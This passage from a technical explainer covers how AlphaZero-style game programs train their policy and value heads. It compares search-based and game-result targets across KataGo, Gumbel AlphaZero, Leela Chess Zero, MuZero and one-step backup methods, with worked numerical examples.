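The policy head's input doesn't include which moves received noise, so the head learns an average over many searches. As a result, every poor move gets slightly too much probability. Danihelka and colleagues point out that if the policy were already optimal, the noise would make the search's policy worse than the network's.

Reducing the noise would leave more good moves undiscovered. Wu in fact found that AlphaZero's noise was sometimes too weak: if a surprising move got a bad first evaluation, the search dropped it before finding out that it was good. KataGo therefore forces the search to give each root move that has received any visits a minimum number of them,

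n_forced = √(2 · p(a) · N)

where p(a) includes the noise. A move with a noisy probability of 0.10 gets at least 13 of 800 simulations. Because of the square root, the forced share of the visits shrinks as the search gets longer.

KataGo then removes these forced visits from the training target, a step that Wu calls policy target pruning. It finds the most-visited move and subtracts up to n_forced visits from each of the others. The subtraction stops once the ordinary selection rule, given the final search values, would prefer the move being pruned to the most-visited one. A move that pruning reduces to a single visit loses that one too. Moves that the search found to be good have high selection scores and keep their visits, so pruning mostly removes from π the forced visits that the search used to check bad moves.

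In Wu's comparison of two small networks, the one trained with forced visits and pruning gave less probability to many bad moves near the edge of the board. Each of KataGo's main changes, including this one, made learning more efficient in his test runs. The best way to spread visits during a search isn't necessarily the best target for a network to imitate. AlphaZero trains the policy head on the search's visit counts, so any change to how the search explores also changes what the policy head learns.

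### Short searches

With the same compute, a program that uses 50 simulations per move can play many more games than one that uses 800. But in a short search λ is large and the target stays close to p. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) notes that short searches that mostly repeat the move the network already ranked first produce many positions but little new information for the policy.

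KataGo mixes full and quick searches. At first it ran a full search of 600 simulations on a quarter of the turns and a quick search of 100 on the rest, later raising these to 1,000 and 200. Only the turns with a full search went into the training data, so the policy head was never trained to match visit counts from quick searches. The quick searches still helped the value head, because games took less computation to finish and so produced more results to learn from.

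Grill and colleagues instead changed the target from visit counts to the exact solution y. In a short search, visit counts give ratios of small whole numbers, so they can't express fine differences. And when the search discovers a strong move late, it runs out of simulations before the move's visit count reflects its strength. Using y avoids both problems, because a program can compute it directly from p and q when the search ends.

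They tested this on MuZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaZero, which learns its own model of the game instead of being told the rules. On the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man, with only 5 simulations per move, using y in place of the visit counts at every stage gave much better results, and most of the gain came from using it as the training target. With 50 simulations, changing the target alone made no noticeable difference. The theory predicts this, because the gap between the visit counts and y shrinks as the search gets longer. The formula is therefore a fair description of what the policy head learned in a network trained on long searches, such as AlphaZero's 800 simulations.

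Frankston and Howard go further and give up the adaptive search. Their program allocates simulations in proportion to p at every position in the tree, regardless of the results, and then computes y from the bottom of the tree up to the root. The visit counts therefore only repeat p, and all the new information from the search is in q. The networks still matched the quality of ordinary AlphaZero-style training on Connect Four, Dots and Boxes and Othello in about a third of the time, largely because the fixed search runs faster on graphics processors.

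### Gumbel AlphaZero and later targets

Danihelka and colleagues redesigned the root search so that even two simulations could improve the policy. Their program, Gumbel AlphaZero, adds a random number from the Gumbel distribution to each move's raw score and examines the moves with the highest totals. This is equivalent to sampling several different moves from p, so the program sometimes examines less likely moves. With 200 simulations and 16 moves, it divides the simulations into four rounds and drops the worse half of the moves after each round. If the search values are correct, the remaining move is on average at least as good as one drawn from p. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, notes that this guarantee is unusual among variants of tree search.

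The visit counts now mostly reflect the schedule of rounds, so they would make a poor target. Gumbel AlphaZero instead trains the policy head on

π′(a) ∝ p(a) · exp(σ(q(a)))

where σ multiplies q by a factor that grows with the number of visits to the most-visited move. A move that the search never visited has no q of its own. The program fills the gap with an estimate of how good the position is under the current policy, so an unvisited move counts as average, not as bad.

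In the counterexample with true values 0, 0 and 1, this reverses the push. The third move, which the search did not visit, gets the position's average value, 0.2, while the two visited moves have turned out to be worth 0. With the constants from the Go experiments, the target puts more than 99.9 percent of the probability on the unvisited move.

That is the right answer here, but only if the estimate of 0.2 is accurate. If the value head had overestimated the third move and it were a blunder, the target would still give it just as much probability. *Particle Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) raises this danger for games in which one bad move can lose at once. Its method keeps the filled-in values for the training target but chooses the move to play only from those the search has visited.

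The choice of target matters most when the search uses few simulations. On 9×9 Go, MuZero failed to learn with 16 or fewer simulations per move, while Gumbel MuZero learned reliably with 2. With 400 simulations, Gumbel MuZero matched or slightly exceeded MuZero on full-sized Go and matched it on chess.

Gumbel AlphaZero applies the same σ to every move in a position, so a search value based on one visit counts as much as one based on a hundred. Oren and colleagues correct this with a target that weights each move's advantage over the average by how certain it is, treating it as more certain the more visits the move has had. In 9×9 Go this gained about 108 Elo over Gumbel AlphaZero, averaged over five training runs. When they added an output that predicts the value of every move, so that unvisited moves no longer all received the same estimate, the lead grew to 277 Elo. Adding the same output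 to the original Gumbel AlphaZero made it weaker, presumably because it had no way to discount poor predictions.

### The same update with learned values

The search target is similar to the target of MPO, a model-free algorithm. Both solve an optimisation problem over p and q, and MPO maximises almost the same expression, with the two arguments of the KL penalty swapped. Its solution is proportional to p(a) · exp(q(a)/λ). For the values in the worked example, this gives 0.14, 0.14 and 0.72, close to the visit-count target of 0.17, 0.10 and 0.73. Grill and colleagues conclude that AlphaZero is approximately a policy-optimisation method that happens to use tree search to estimate its move values.

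They are right about the form of the update, but MPO takes q from a network trained to predict the outcomes of past play, while AlphaZero takes it from a search of the current position. Suppose that C in the example wins by a tactic that the learned values don't reflect, so its q is 0 instead of 0.5. MPO's formula then gives 0.46, 0.46 and 0.08, and training lowers the winning move's probability. A search can find the tactic and raise that probability the first time the tactic arises. A target built from q is therefore a search target if a search produced q, whichever formula turns q into probabilities.

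The distinction is small when the search is short. A target from two simulations compares two moves by the value head's estimates of the positions after them, which is little more than a learned q would provide. *Muesli* (Hessel, Danihelka and colleagues, 2021) matched MuZero's results on Atari without deep search. It combined an update of this family with learning a model of the game as an extra training task.

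Atari is a lenient test, however, because few of its games require one exact sequence of moves against an opponent who will punish any other. Hamrick and colleagues (2021), in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, studied MuZero on a wider set of tasks that included Sokoban and 9×9 Go. They found that planning helped most during learning, by computing targets and generating data. In chess, where a single quiet move can refute a plan, q at the root of a long search averages hundreds of value-head outputs from positions several moves ahead. The accuracy of those outputs limits what the policy head can learn from the search.

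## The value head: learning to predict game results

The value head learns to evaluate positions by training on finished games. Its target for each position is the game result z, regardless of the value the search gave that position.

### What squared error rewards

One game is weak evidence about a position. Suppose the searching agent could return to the same position many times and play on, and the player to move won 70 percent of the games, drew 10 percent and lost 20 percent. The average result, written E[z], is 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5. For any output v, the average loss over these games is

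E[(z − v)²] = (E[z] − v)² + Var(z)

The variance, Var(z), measures how widely the results scatter around their average. Here it is 0.65 whatever the network outputs, so only the first term depends on v. That term is smallest at v = 0.5.

Each example moves v in proportion to z − v. At v = 0.5, this difference is +0.5 for a win, −0.5 for a draw and −1.5 for a loss, so the moves cancel out over 70 wins, 10 draws and 20 losses. Training v on game results in this way is Monte Carlo policy evaluation, which estimates how good a way of playing is by averaging the results of complete games played that way. Silver and colleagues describe the winner of a self-play game as "a sample of the value".

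A perfect value head would still have an average loss of 0.65 in this position. A high value loss can therefore mean either that the head predicts badly or that the players' games are hard to predict.

KataGo and the Hex programs used cross-entropy instead of squared error. This loss is smallest when the output equals the true probability of a win, so the head still learns an expected result. If the head outputs only that one number, a certain draw and a position that each side wins half the time both get a value of 0. Leela distinguishes them with separate outputs for win, draw and loss.

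In the example, the average result of 100 games from one position would still have a standard error of 0.08, and self-play rarely repeats a middlegame position. The value head therefore has to pool results from similar positions, as a policy gradient does, so its accuracy depends on which differences between positions it can detect.

### Whose result the head predicts

An expected result depends on who plays the rest of the game. For the original AlphaGo, Silver and colleagues defined the value of a position under a policy p as

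v^p(s) = E[z | position s, both players choose their moves by p]

"Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search" compares value networks based on games played by two policies, one that imitated humans and a refined version that beat it. The value network based on the stronger policy's games worked better in AlphaGo's search.

In AlphaZero the player is the searching agent, and its results can differ widely from those of the raw policy. Suppose White can force a win by sacrificing a rook, every other move leads to a draw, and both sides play correctly after White's choice. Partway through training, the raw policy gives the sacrifice a probability of 5 percent, but the search finds that it wins and gives it 90 percent of its visits.

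| Who plays on | Chance of the sacrifice | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| Raw policy | 5% | 0.05 |
| Searching agent in a training game, drawing its move from π | 90% | 0.90 |
| Searching agent in a match, playing the most-visited move | 100% | 1.00 |

The figure for the raw policy is on the high side, because the policy would also have to find the follow-up moves without search. Training pushes the value head's output towards 0.9. To produce that output, the head has to recognise from a single evaluation of the position that White is winning, although the same network's policy head gives the winning move a probability of only 5 percent. Learning to predict a model-free target can therefore require the network to learn what a search would find.

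This knowledge can reduce the loss substantially. Suppose 100 positions look alike to the network, and the sacrifice works in 30 of them and the other 70 are drawn. A head that can't tell them apart minimises its loss by giving all of them 0.27, for an average loss of 0.197. A head that separates them can give 0.9 to the 30 and 0 to the rest, which cuts the average loss to 0.027. The network could separate them by working out the sacrifice and the replies to it, or by recognising arrangements of pieces in which such sacrifices usually work. If both methods give the same outputs, the loss is the same.

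Silver and colleagues tested AlphaGo's value network on positions from human expert games. They predicted each game's result in two ways, with one evaluation by the value network and with the average result of 100 games played out from the position by a policy. When the refined policy played those games, the single evaluation was nearly as accurate and took 15,000 times less computation. The network had learned from games played by that same policy, so it had condensed much of what playing on would reveal into one evaluation. The comparison does not show how the network did this, and that policy used no search.

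In Anthony and colleagues' Hex experiments, the raw network played the games, so the value head learned the kind of result in the table's first row. In the rook example, it would learn 0.05. A search that reached this position from an earlier one would at first evaluate it as nearly drawn, and would have to run simulations below it to find the sacrifice again. With a head that outputs 0.9, a single evaluation would already reflect the sacrifice. The value head still made the Hex searches clearly stronger, so a value head can be useful even when it underrates positions that only a search can win.

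The value head learns to predict an average result over several versions of the searching agent. AlphaGo Zero drew its training positions from the latest 500,000 games and played 25,000 games per iteration, so the data covered about 20 iterations, and the oldest games could come from a weaker network. If the current agent has just learned to find the rook sacrifice, many of the labels still come from agents that missed it, so v lags behind the current agent.

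### Exploration and games that stop early

The last two rows of the table differ because the agent explores during training, and in one game out of ten it plays a move that only draws. Willemsen, Baier and Kaisers point out in *Value targets in off-policy AlphaZero* that game results are therefore accurate targets only for an agent that keeps exploring after training, but the agent doesn't explore in a match.

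The error grows with the number of moves at which exploration can cause a mistake. Suppose White has a position that the agent would always win by playing its most-visited moves, but exploration gives each of White's next ten moves a 2 percent chance of turning the win into a draw. If a win counts as 1 and a draw as 0, the expected result is 0.98¹⁰, or about 0.82. Black's mistakes can't make up for this, because White was already winning. More games make the estimate more precise, but it stays near 0.82. Willemsen and colleagues propose a target that follows the search's preferred moves instead.

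Measurements of the value loss fit this account. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* tested trained networks on two sets of positions. The first set came from self-play games with exploration, and the second came from inside the search trees and was played to the end without exploration. In Connect Four, AlphaZero's average squared error was 0.196 on the first set and 0.161 on the second. In 9×9 Go, it was 0.293 and 0.244. The researchers attribute the lower errors on the second set to the absence of random moves, although the two sets also contained different positions.

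Labels can also be wrong because a game stopped early. Silver and colleagues set AlphaGo Zero's resignation threshold so that it would have won fewer than 5 percent of the games it resigned. They checked this by playing 10 percent of games to the end. AlphaZero also scored chess and shogi games as draws when they exceeded a maximum length, so a player who was slowly winning got a label of 0.

### One result for a whole game

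A game of 100 moves gives the policy head 100 different targets, one from each search, while the value head gets a single result repeated 100 times with alternating sign. AlphaGo Zero's three-day run drew about 1.43 billion training examples from 4.9 million games, or about 290 per game. Most of these examples carried separate information for the policy head, but the value head had only 4.9 million independent results to learn from.

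All positions from a game have the same result label, and successive Go positions differ by a single stone, so a network can learn to recognise a particular game from some unimportant feature and recall who won it. This lowers the training loss but doesn't help the network predict the results of new games. The original AlphaGo avoided this by taking only one position from each game, so it needed 30 million games to get 30 million training positions.

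AlphaGo Zero went back to using every position and relied on a constant supply of new games to limit overfitting. When Silver and colleagues trained the same architecture on a fixed set of human games for comparison, they cut the weight of the value term to one hundredth, partly to avoid overfitting to the results.

Wu calls the game-result target "highly data-limited" and sees a conflict in training the two heads. The policy head needs long searches, while the value head would gain more from many quick games, even if the players were somewhat weaker. KataGo mixes full and quick searches as a compromise.

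Another way to get more results from the same number of moves is to start games in the middle. *Targeted Search Control* introduced Go-Exploit, a program that keeps an archive of earlier positions and begins many of its self-play games from them. These games are shorter, so more of them finish. In each round of training, Go-Exploit completed more than 323 games of Connect Four, compared with 147 for AlphaZero, and more than 147 games of 9×9 Go, compared with 75 for AlphaZero.

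Go-Exploit's value heads were also more accurate than AlphaZero's. On games from the normal starting position, the four versions of Go-Exploit had squared errors between 0.151 and 0.170 in Connect Four, where AlphaZero had 0.196. On 9×9 Go they ranged from 0.214 to 0.241, and AlphaZero had 0.293. The test should have favoured AlphaZero, which had trained only on games from the starting position. Go-Exploit also won about two thirds of its games against AlphaZero on 9×9 Go at the end of training. But besides increasing the number of results, the archive leads to a wider range of positions, especially late ones, and some versions needed less exploration afterwards, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from having more labels.

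A later comparison suggests that the choice of starting positions matters at least as much. In *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero*, Tsai, Chen and colleagues (2026) restart games from positions where the program's evaluation differed most from the result. Across 9×9 Go, 10×10 Othello and 11×11 Hex, their program was on average 77 Elo stronger than AlphaZero and 89 Elo stronger than Go-Exploit, which makes Go-Exploit slightly weaker than AlphaZero on average, despite its shorter games. New game results seem to help most in positions that the value head still evaluates wrongly.

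### Games in which the result teaches little

Board games give a sparse reward, meaning the only feedback comes at the end. Early in training, both players move almost at random, so the result of a game has little to do with its opening, and only positions near the end have predictable results. The value head learns to predict those first. The search then uses these predictions to play better endings, which makes the results of slightly earlier positions predictable too.

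This process can stall. Kong, Ram and Yu (2026), in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, trained AlphaZero on Connect Four and Chomp, two games small enough for a solver to find the perfect move. In Chomp, players take turns choosing a square on a grid and removing it with everything below and to the right, and whoever takes the top-left square loses. On a square board the first player can win by a simple mirroring strategy, and in the sample games AlphaZero found the winning move every time there was one. No simple winning strategy is known for rectangular boards in general. On a 10×11 board AlphaZero chose a winning move in only 47 percent of the positions that had one, and its play became reliable only when little of the board was left. The value loss on rectangular boards levelled off much higher than on square ones and stayed noisy.

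Kong and colleagues also counted how often a player won from a position that was lost against perfect play. In Connect Four, this happened in 117 of 814 such positions, or 14.4 percent. Under perfect play, all 814 would have been labelled −1. If the players lost from the other 697, the average label would be −0.71, which still has the right sign and is a correct forecast of how these players' games end on average.

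One mistake can change the labels of many positions. In one version of the experiment, the policy head also learned from the solver's moves, while the value head still learned from game results. On the 9×10 board this version played much better than plain AlphaZero, but the share of lost positions that the player went on to win rose from 3 to 14 percent. Mistakes made after several correct moves seem to explain the rise. The program made a mistake in 26 of its 60 games, and the first came on average after about six correct moves by the first player. Each correct move had left the opponent in a lost position. If the opponent then won, all six positions were labeled as wins for the opponent. Six such positions in each of 26 games would make 156, close to the 149 observed. Plain AlphaZero usually made a mistake on the first move, so it had few early advantages to lose.

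On the 10×11 board, the same version played all 60 games perfectly, and its value loss fell almost to zero. Positions were still labelled by the same rule, but the players had changed, and their results now matched the theoretical value of each position. Training on the solver's moves may also have improved the trunk that both heads share. The study used three training runs per setting, and Kong and colleagues say they have not fully isolated the cause of AlphaZero's failures.

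### What the value head can leave out

The value head is trained to predict the game result, which does not specify a move. Two positions that White wins 90 percent of the time have the same expected label, even if one is won by a rook sacrifice and the other by a quiet king move in an endgame. This label does not directly train the value head to output which move wins, how long the win takes or what the opponent's best defence is. A program can still use the value head to choose a move by evaluating the position after each legal move, but this takes a separate pass through the network for each position.

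In Go the label also omits the margin, so wins by half a point and by fifty points are both +1, and it doesn't show where on the board the game was decided. Wu describes a game lost because the network misjudged one region. The result alone doesn't identify which feature of the position was responsible, so it takes many games to separate the real cause from everything else on the board. KataGo therefore also predicts the final score and who will own each point at the end. These extra, model-free targets come from the finished board, and they noticeably sped up learning, even after the networks had become strong.

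Information that the label omits may still be useful inside the network. Computing where the rook would go and whether the king could escape may help separate the 30 winning positions from the 70 drawn ones. Training then pushes the value head to use that computation if the trunk can provide it, but only as far as it improves the forecast. If White has two winning sacrifices, detecting either one is enough to predict the win. If White is a queen ahead and will win anyway, the sacrifice barely changes the expected result, so training on z does very little to make the network detect it.

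## Value targets taken from the search instead of the game result

In the original AlphaZero, the policy head learns from the search and the value head learns from game results. Many later systems train the value head on the search too. Each search produces a value for the position as well as visit counts, and the program can store that value as the value head's target without extra computation. The value head then learns to predict in one network pass the value that the search computed using hundreds of passes.

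Taking value targets from search is older than AlphaZero. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (Boige, Boumaza and Scherrer, 2026) cites a 2009 program by Veness and colleagues that learned to evaluate chess positions from the results of its own minimax searches. The program reached master level with a simple linear evaluation function.

### A family of value targets

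Willemsen and colleagues, who objected that game results include the agent's exploratory moves, describe a family of targets with three settings. To label a position, the program goes from it to a later position and takes the value there. The settings are:

- **Steps along the real game.** The program follows the moves that the players actually made.
- **Steps down the search tree.** From the position it has reached, the program follows the most-visited move at each level of the tree that the search built there.
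- **Number of samples.** The program takes either a single evaluation or the average of all the evaluations in that part of the tree.

Four targets fit into this scheme:

| Target | Steps along the real game | Steps down the search tree | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | To the end | 0 | One |
| Soft-Z | 0 | 0 | Many |
| A0C | 0 | 1 | Many |
| A0GB | 0 | To the end of the tree | One |

Soft-Z is the search value of the position. A0C comes from a version of AlphaZero that Moerland and colleagues built for tasks with continuous actions, such as choosing an angle. Willemsen and colleagues proposed A0GB, which stands for "AlphaZero with greedy backups".

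These targets can differ widely, as the worked example for the policy head shows. A search of 100 simulations gave moves A, B and C about 16, 10 and 74 visits, and their search values were 0, 0.1 and 0.5. Soft-Z averages the three values, weighted by visits, and gets a target of about 0.38. A0C uses the search value of C, 0.5. A0GB follows the most-visited moves from C to the last position in the tree and uses the value head's output there. If that output is 0.8 from the original player's side, the target is 0.8. AlphaZero's target is +1, 0 or −1, depending on how the game ended.

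Soft-Z is lower than A0C here because the search spent 26 simulations on moves that a player in a match wouldn't choose. A0C removes this exploration at the first move but not at later ones. A0GB removes all of it, but relies on a single output of the value head. Its path also becomes less reliable further down the tree, where fewer simulations have compared the moves. Of the three, soft-Z therefore has the most bias and the least noise, and A0GB the reverse. Willemsen and colleagues rate AlphaZero's own target as high in both bias and noise, since it includes a whole game's exploration and is a single sample.

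"Bias" here means only the difference between the policy a target describes and the greedy policy used in matches. A search target also contains the value head's errors, which Willemsen and colleagues treat as a separate and temporary problem.

Soft-Z, A0C and A0GB are all search targets, because the program can't compute them without searching the position. To match soft-Z, the value head must predict an average over the good and bad lines that the search tried. To match A0GB, it must give the current position the same value it would give the position at the end of the search's preferred line. A0GB therefore encourages internal look-ahead more directly than soft-Z does, although a network could still learn to match the target by recognising patterns.

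Search values can also label positions that never occurred in a game. A search evaluates hundreds of positions, but AlphaZero trains only on the one at the root, because the others have no game result. Willemsen and colleagues suggest also training the value head on some of the other positions, much as the 2009 chess program did.

### A corridor and two board games

Willemsen and colleagues first compared the four targets in a one-player puzzle small enough for a table of values to replace the network. The agent walks along a corridor of length 8 and can move right, up or down. Reaching the end earns a reward of 0.1. Moving up or down ends the game, with a reward of 0 in one direction and −1 in the other.

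Exploration causes trouble here because accidental moves lower the average result. Suppose the agent is seven moves from the 0.1 reward and has a 2 percent chance at each move of stepping into a −1 exit by accident. It reaches the reward with probability 0.98⁷, or about 0.87, so its average result is 0.87 × 0.1 − 0.13, or about −0.05. Leaving at once for a reward of 0 is better for an agent that keeps exploring, but an agent that stopped exploring after training could collect 0.1 every time.

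Each version trained for 40,000 games with 100 simulations per move, and only A0GB learned to prefer moving right in every state. The targets also affected how often the agents reached state 7, far along the corridor. The agent trained on game results visited it only 14 times in all its games, compared with 43 times for soft-Z, 106 for A0C and 540 for A0GB. Low value estimates made the search avoid the far end, which left little data to correct those estimates.

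The results were different in the board games. Willemsen and colleagues trained networks on Connect Four and on a 6×6 version of Breakthrough, a game in which players race to get a piece to the far side of the board. They tested the Connect Four networks as raw policies against a plain tree search with 200 simulations. In Breakthrough, the opponent was an AlphaZero agent trained on the results of 50,000 games. In both games, all three search targets led to faster learning and a stronger final player than game results did, with little difference between the three.

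Removing exploration can't explain most of the improvement, since soft-Z keeps the most exploration of the three and did about as well as A0GB. Willemsen and colleagues suggest that noise may matter more than bias in these games, or that limited tuning hid the differences. They had tuned the exploration settings for AlphaZero's target, so the comparison didn't favour the alternatives. In a separate Connect Four test, training on A0GB targets was less sensitive to the temperature used in training than training on game results.

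The Connect Four result also shows that the choice of value target can affect the policy head. The networks' training differed only in the value target, but their raw policies differed in strength. Better value estimates improve the searches that the policy head imitates, and the two heads also share a trunk.

### The search as a teacher

Leela's developers had another reason for using search values. In 2018, *Understanding Training against Q as Knowledge Distillation*, by development team member Cyanogenoid, compared the method to knowledge distillation, in which a "student" network learns to match the outputs of a stronger, usually larger, "teacher" network. Cyanogenoid argued that search can also provide a stronger teacher for the value head, because a network that evaluates 800 positions before giving its answer should be more accurate than the same network evaluating one.

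Cyanogenoid's experiments used ordinary distillation on a fixed set of chess games, with a teacher of 40 residual blocks and a student of 10. The student reached a policy loss of 1.546, compared with 1.496 for the teacher and 1.591 for a network of the student's size trained without a teacher. Its value error was also about halfway between those of the other two networks. A teacher of the same size as the student made early training much faster but didn't improve the final result.

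This supports the claim that a stronger teacher helps, but the teacher in these experiments was a larger network, not a search. Cyanogenoid also likens the search value to an ensemble, in which several predictors' errors partly cancel. However, a search averages one network's outputs for many later positions rather than different networks' outputs for the same position, so averaging doesn't remove a mistake that the network makes in all of them.

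Cyanogenoid favoured a mixture of the search value and the game result, partly because of the risk of a feedback loop. Developers at Oracle had already found such a mixture promising. Suppose a new value head outputs 0 for every position. A search from the opening doesn't reach the end of the game, so the average of its evaluations is also 0. The target equals the output, and the value head learns nothing from this example. Only searches close to the end of a game bring in new information, which then has to spread back through earlier positions. A value head that wrongly favours some kind of position can also get its own error back as a target.

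The other reason was the horizon effect, the errors that arise when decisive events lie deeper than the search reaches. In a fortress, for example, the weaker side has a defence that the stronger side can't break, so the game is a draw despite the difference in material. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) describes a fortress from a game between Leela and Stockfish. Stockfish rated the position +7 after searching 11 billion positions. Its evaluation stayed above +3, which normally means an almost certain win, for more than 100 moves, but the game was drawn. A value head trained only on such search values would learn to predict a win, whereas the game result gives a target of 0 for every position in the game.

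Leela's version of the mixture is

target = r · q + (1 − r) · z

where q is the search value, z is the game result and r is a number between 0 and 1. Take the earlier example of a position with an average result of 0.5, where single results have a standard deviation of 0.81. Suppose the search always rates it at 0.6. With r = 0.5, the average target is 0.55 and its standard deviation is 0.40. The mixture halves the noise of the game result and also halves the error of the search.

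### What Leela's networks trained on

The run history in Leela Chess Zero's *Unsorted docs from GitHub wiki* records this mixture for T52, a 2019 test run with a small network. It gives the formula but no value for r, and it doesn't report whether the mixture made the network stronger.

Four more test runs, T53 to T56, used T52's settings. It is unclear from the history whether the long runs that followed kept the mixture. The changes listed for T60, which ran from July 2019 to January 2022, include a step called "deblunder", whose name suggests a correction for results decided by a blunder. Willemsen and colleagues proposed, but did not test, a target of this kind that would follow the real game until the first exploratory move and then switch to the search tree.

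Later transformers learned from game results and search values through separate outputs. Monroe and Chalmers' networks have three value heads on one trunk:

- The *result* head predicts a win, draw or loss from the game result.
- The *q* head predicts the value estimate that the search produced during self-play.
- The *short-term* head predicts a weighted average of the value estimates at later positions in the same game, on average about six positions ahead.

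The q and short-term heads also learn to predict the size of their own errors. Monroe and Chalmers added the extra targets to speed up training and improve the final network, as similar additions had done in Go. In the loss, the game result and the search value both have a weight of 1, but they don't necessarily affect the trunk equally, because one uses cross-entropy and the other squared error.

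Monroe and Chalmers took their search values from stored games played by a different network, an earlier transformer of about 100 million parameters that searched 600 nodes per move. Their largest network has 243 million parameters, so the student is larger than the network inside its teacher. This is closer to ordinary distillation than Cyanogenoid's proposal, because the teacher stays fixed as the student improves.

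The value targets are less clear for the network that interpretability researchers have studied most closely. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, by Jenner and colleagues (2024), examined this network, which Monroe and Chalmers call "an older iteration" of their transformers. The available descriptions of Leela's training differ. The run history describes a single target that mixes q and z, Monroe and Chalmers describe separate heads, and the 2026 *Chessformer* paper describes a value head trained on game results. These descriptions concern different networks, so they may all be correct, but none establishes how the older network was trained. It is therefore unsafe to assume that its trunk was trained only on model-free value targets.

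### MuZero's two value targets

MuZero, which learns its own model of the game, uses different value targets for board games and Atari games. Borges and Oliveira (2021), in *Combining Off and On-Policy Training in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe both. In board games the target is the final result, as in AlphaZero. In Atari games the player collects points throughout a game that can last thousands of moves. MuZero therefore adds up the rewards of the next n moves and uses an estimate for everything after them:

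z_t = u_(t+1) + γ·u_(t+2) + … + γ^(n−1)·u_(t+n) + γ^n·v_(t+n)

Here u is the reward after each move, v_(t+n) is the estimated value of the position n moves later, and γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. With n = 3, γ = 0.9, rewards of 1, 0 and 2, and an estimate of 5, the target is 1 + 0 + 1.62 + 3.65, or about 6.3.

The target's effect on the network depends on where the estimate comes from. If the estimate were the raw output of the value head, the target would be model-free, like the bootstrapping without search described earlier. In DeepMind's published pseudocode for MuZero, however, the estimate is the search value of the later position, so the target combines what happened over n real moves with the result of a search that starts after them. In Willemsen and colleagues' scheme, this target takes n steps along the real game and none down the search tree,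 and averages many samples. It would be soft-Z with n = 0, and AlphaZero's target if n reached the end of the game.

The value loss also differs, with squared error used for board games and cross-entropy for Atari games, where the value head outputs a probability distribution over a range of possible values. The open-source framework in *MiniZero* (Wu, Guei and colleagues, 2023) also uses game results as value targets for Go and Othello and n-step targets for Atari.

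In both versions, MuZero trains the value head on predicted future states as well as on the current position. The network encodes the current position as a list of numbers, then predicts how each of the next few moves in the game record changes those numbers. After each move, the value head is trained to match the target for the position reached in the real game. AlphaZero's training doesn't involve following a sequence of moves like this. The network only has to follow the recorded moves, not find them.

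Borges and Oliveira extended the idea behind A0GB to MuZero. They followed the most-visited moves down each search tree, played those moves in a copy of the real game to get the true rewards, and added the resulting sequence to the training data. In three test environments, training on the right combination of real and simulated sequences converged faster and earned higher rewards than ordinary MuZero. The method requires the program to be able to copy the game or reverse its moves, and MuZero was designed not to need this ability.

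### Accurate values from one-step backups

Search targets don't have to come from deep searches. Boige and colleagues trained a value network with one-step backups, which try each legal move and keep the best resulting value:

y(s) = max_a [R(s,a) − V(s_a)]

R(s,a) is the reward, which is zero unless the move ends the game, and V(s_a) is the network's value for the position after move a. V has a minus sign because it gives the value from the opponent's side. The full formula also allows for a discount factor. The program has no policy head and no tree search. In self-play it makes the move with the best value 70 percent of the time and a random move otherwise. The random moves affect which positions come up, but they don't directly affect the targets, because each target uses the best move rather than the move played.

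None of the 20 training runs on each of Connect Four and 7×7 Hex diverged, even though taking value targets from the search combines a neural network, bootstrapping and a target policy different from the one that plays the games. Reinforcement-learning researchers call this combination the "deadly triad" because it can make value estimates diverge.

Boige and colleagues hypothesize that alternating turns may reduce overestimation in two-player games. Taking the maximum of several noisy values tends to pick one that is too high. But an overestimate for one player becomes an underestimate for the opponent one move earlier, so the errors may partly cancel.

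The experiments used Connect Four and 7×7 Hex because solvers can determine the exact result of any position under perfect play. The AlphaZero runs used the same kind of network and number of training positions as the one-step method, with between 32 and 512 simulations per move. In both games, the one-step method learned more accurate values, even when AlphaZero used 512 simulations, and its lead grew during training. It also needed much less computation. On Connect Four it trained for about two hours, while AlphaZero took between three hours and two days, although the machines varied.

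The finished programs then played each other. The one-step program chose its move by evaluating the position after each legal move, at most 7 in Connect Four and 49 in Hex, while AlphaZero ran 512 simulations. On a scale from −1 to +1, the one-step program scored −0.09 ± 0.04 in Connect Four, slightly in AlphaZero's favour. In Hex it scored +0.38 ± 0.09. Hex has no draws, so it won about 69 percent of those games.

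The measure of value accuracy somewhat favours the one-step method. It compares each output with the result of perfect play, but a value head trained on game results learns how games between imperfect, exploring players end, so part of its measured error may come from predicting those games accurately. The main test positions also came from random play, which the one-step program had probably encountered more often.

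Boige and colleagues' next experiment avoids these objections by measuring play. They kept AlphaZero's policy head and tree search but replaced its value estimates with those of the one-step network. AlphaZero then made fewer errors against the perfect solver in both games, at every number of simulations they tried. In Connect Four, the one-step values also gave stronger play in a plain minimax search with no policy head. The one-step values are therefore more useful for search, at least in these games.

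In the larger games of Othello and 9×9 Go, the one-step program lost to MiniZero's AlphaZero agents, which used 200 simulations per move. But MiniZero became stronger when its search used the one-step network's values in place of its own. The one-step method had learned good values, but looking only one move ahead wasn't enough to find the best moves with them.

The games and networks were small. The Connect Four and Hex networks used simple layers of 256 units, and the Othello and Go networks had three residual blocks, compared with AlphaZero's 20. Boige and colleagues didn't test chess or full-sized Go, where a one-step backup has to carry information through many more moves. Othello and 9×9 Go had no perfect solver, so they could compare the programs only with each other.

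The experiment also shows that the depth of a search target doesn't limit what the value head can learn from it. With exact values, 42 rounds of one-step backups can carry results back through a whole game of Connect Four. The final network can then correctly value a position where the win is many moves away, even though no search during training went more than one move deep.

| System | Value target | Kind of pressure |
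|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero; MuZero on board games | Game result | Model-free |
| Soft-Z | Search value of the position | Search |
| A0C | Search value of the most-visited move | Search |
| A0GB | Value head's output at the end of the most-visited line | Search |
| Leela, test run T52 | Weighted average of search value and game result | Both, on one output |
| Monroe and Chalmers, result head | Game result | Model-free |
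| Monroe and Chalmers, q head | Search value of the position | Search |
| Monroe and Chalmers, short-term head | Average of search values at later positions in the game | Mixed: real moves, then search |
| MuZero on Atari | Rewards over n moves plus the search value after them | Mixed: real moves, then search |
| Boige and colleagues | Best value after any legal move | Search, one move deep |

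## The shared trunk: where the two pressures meet

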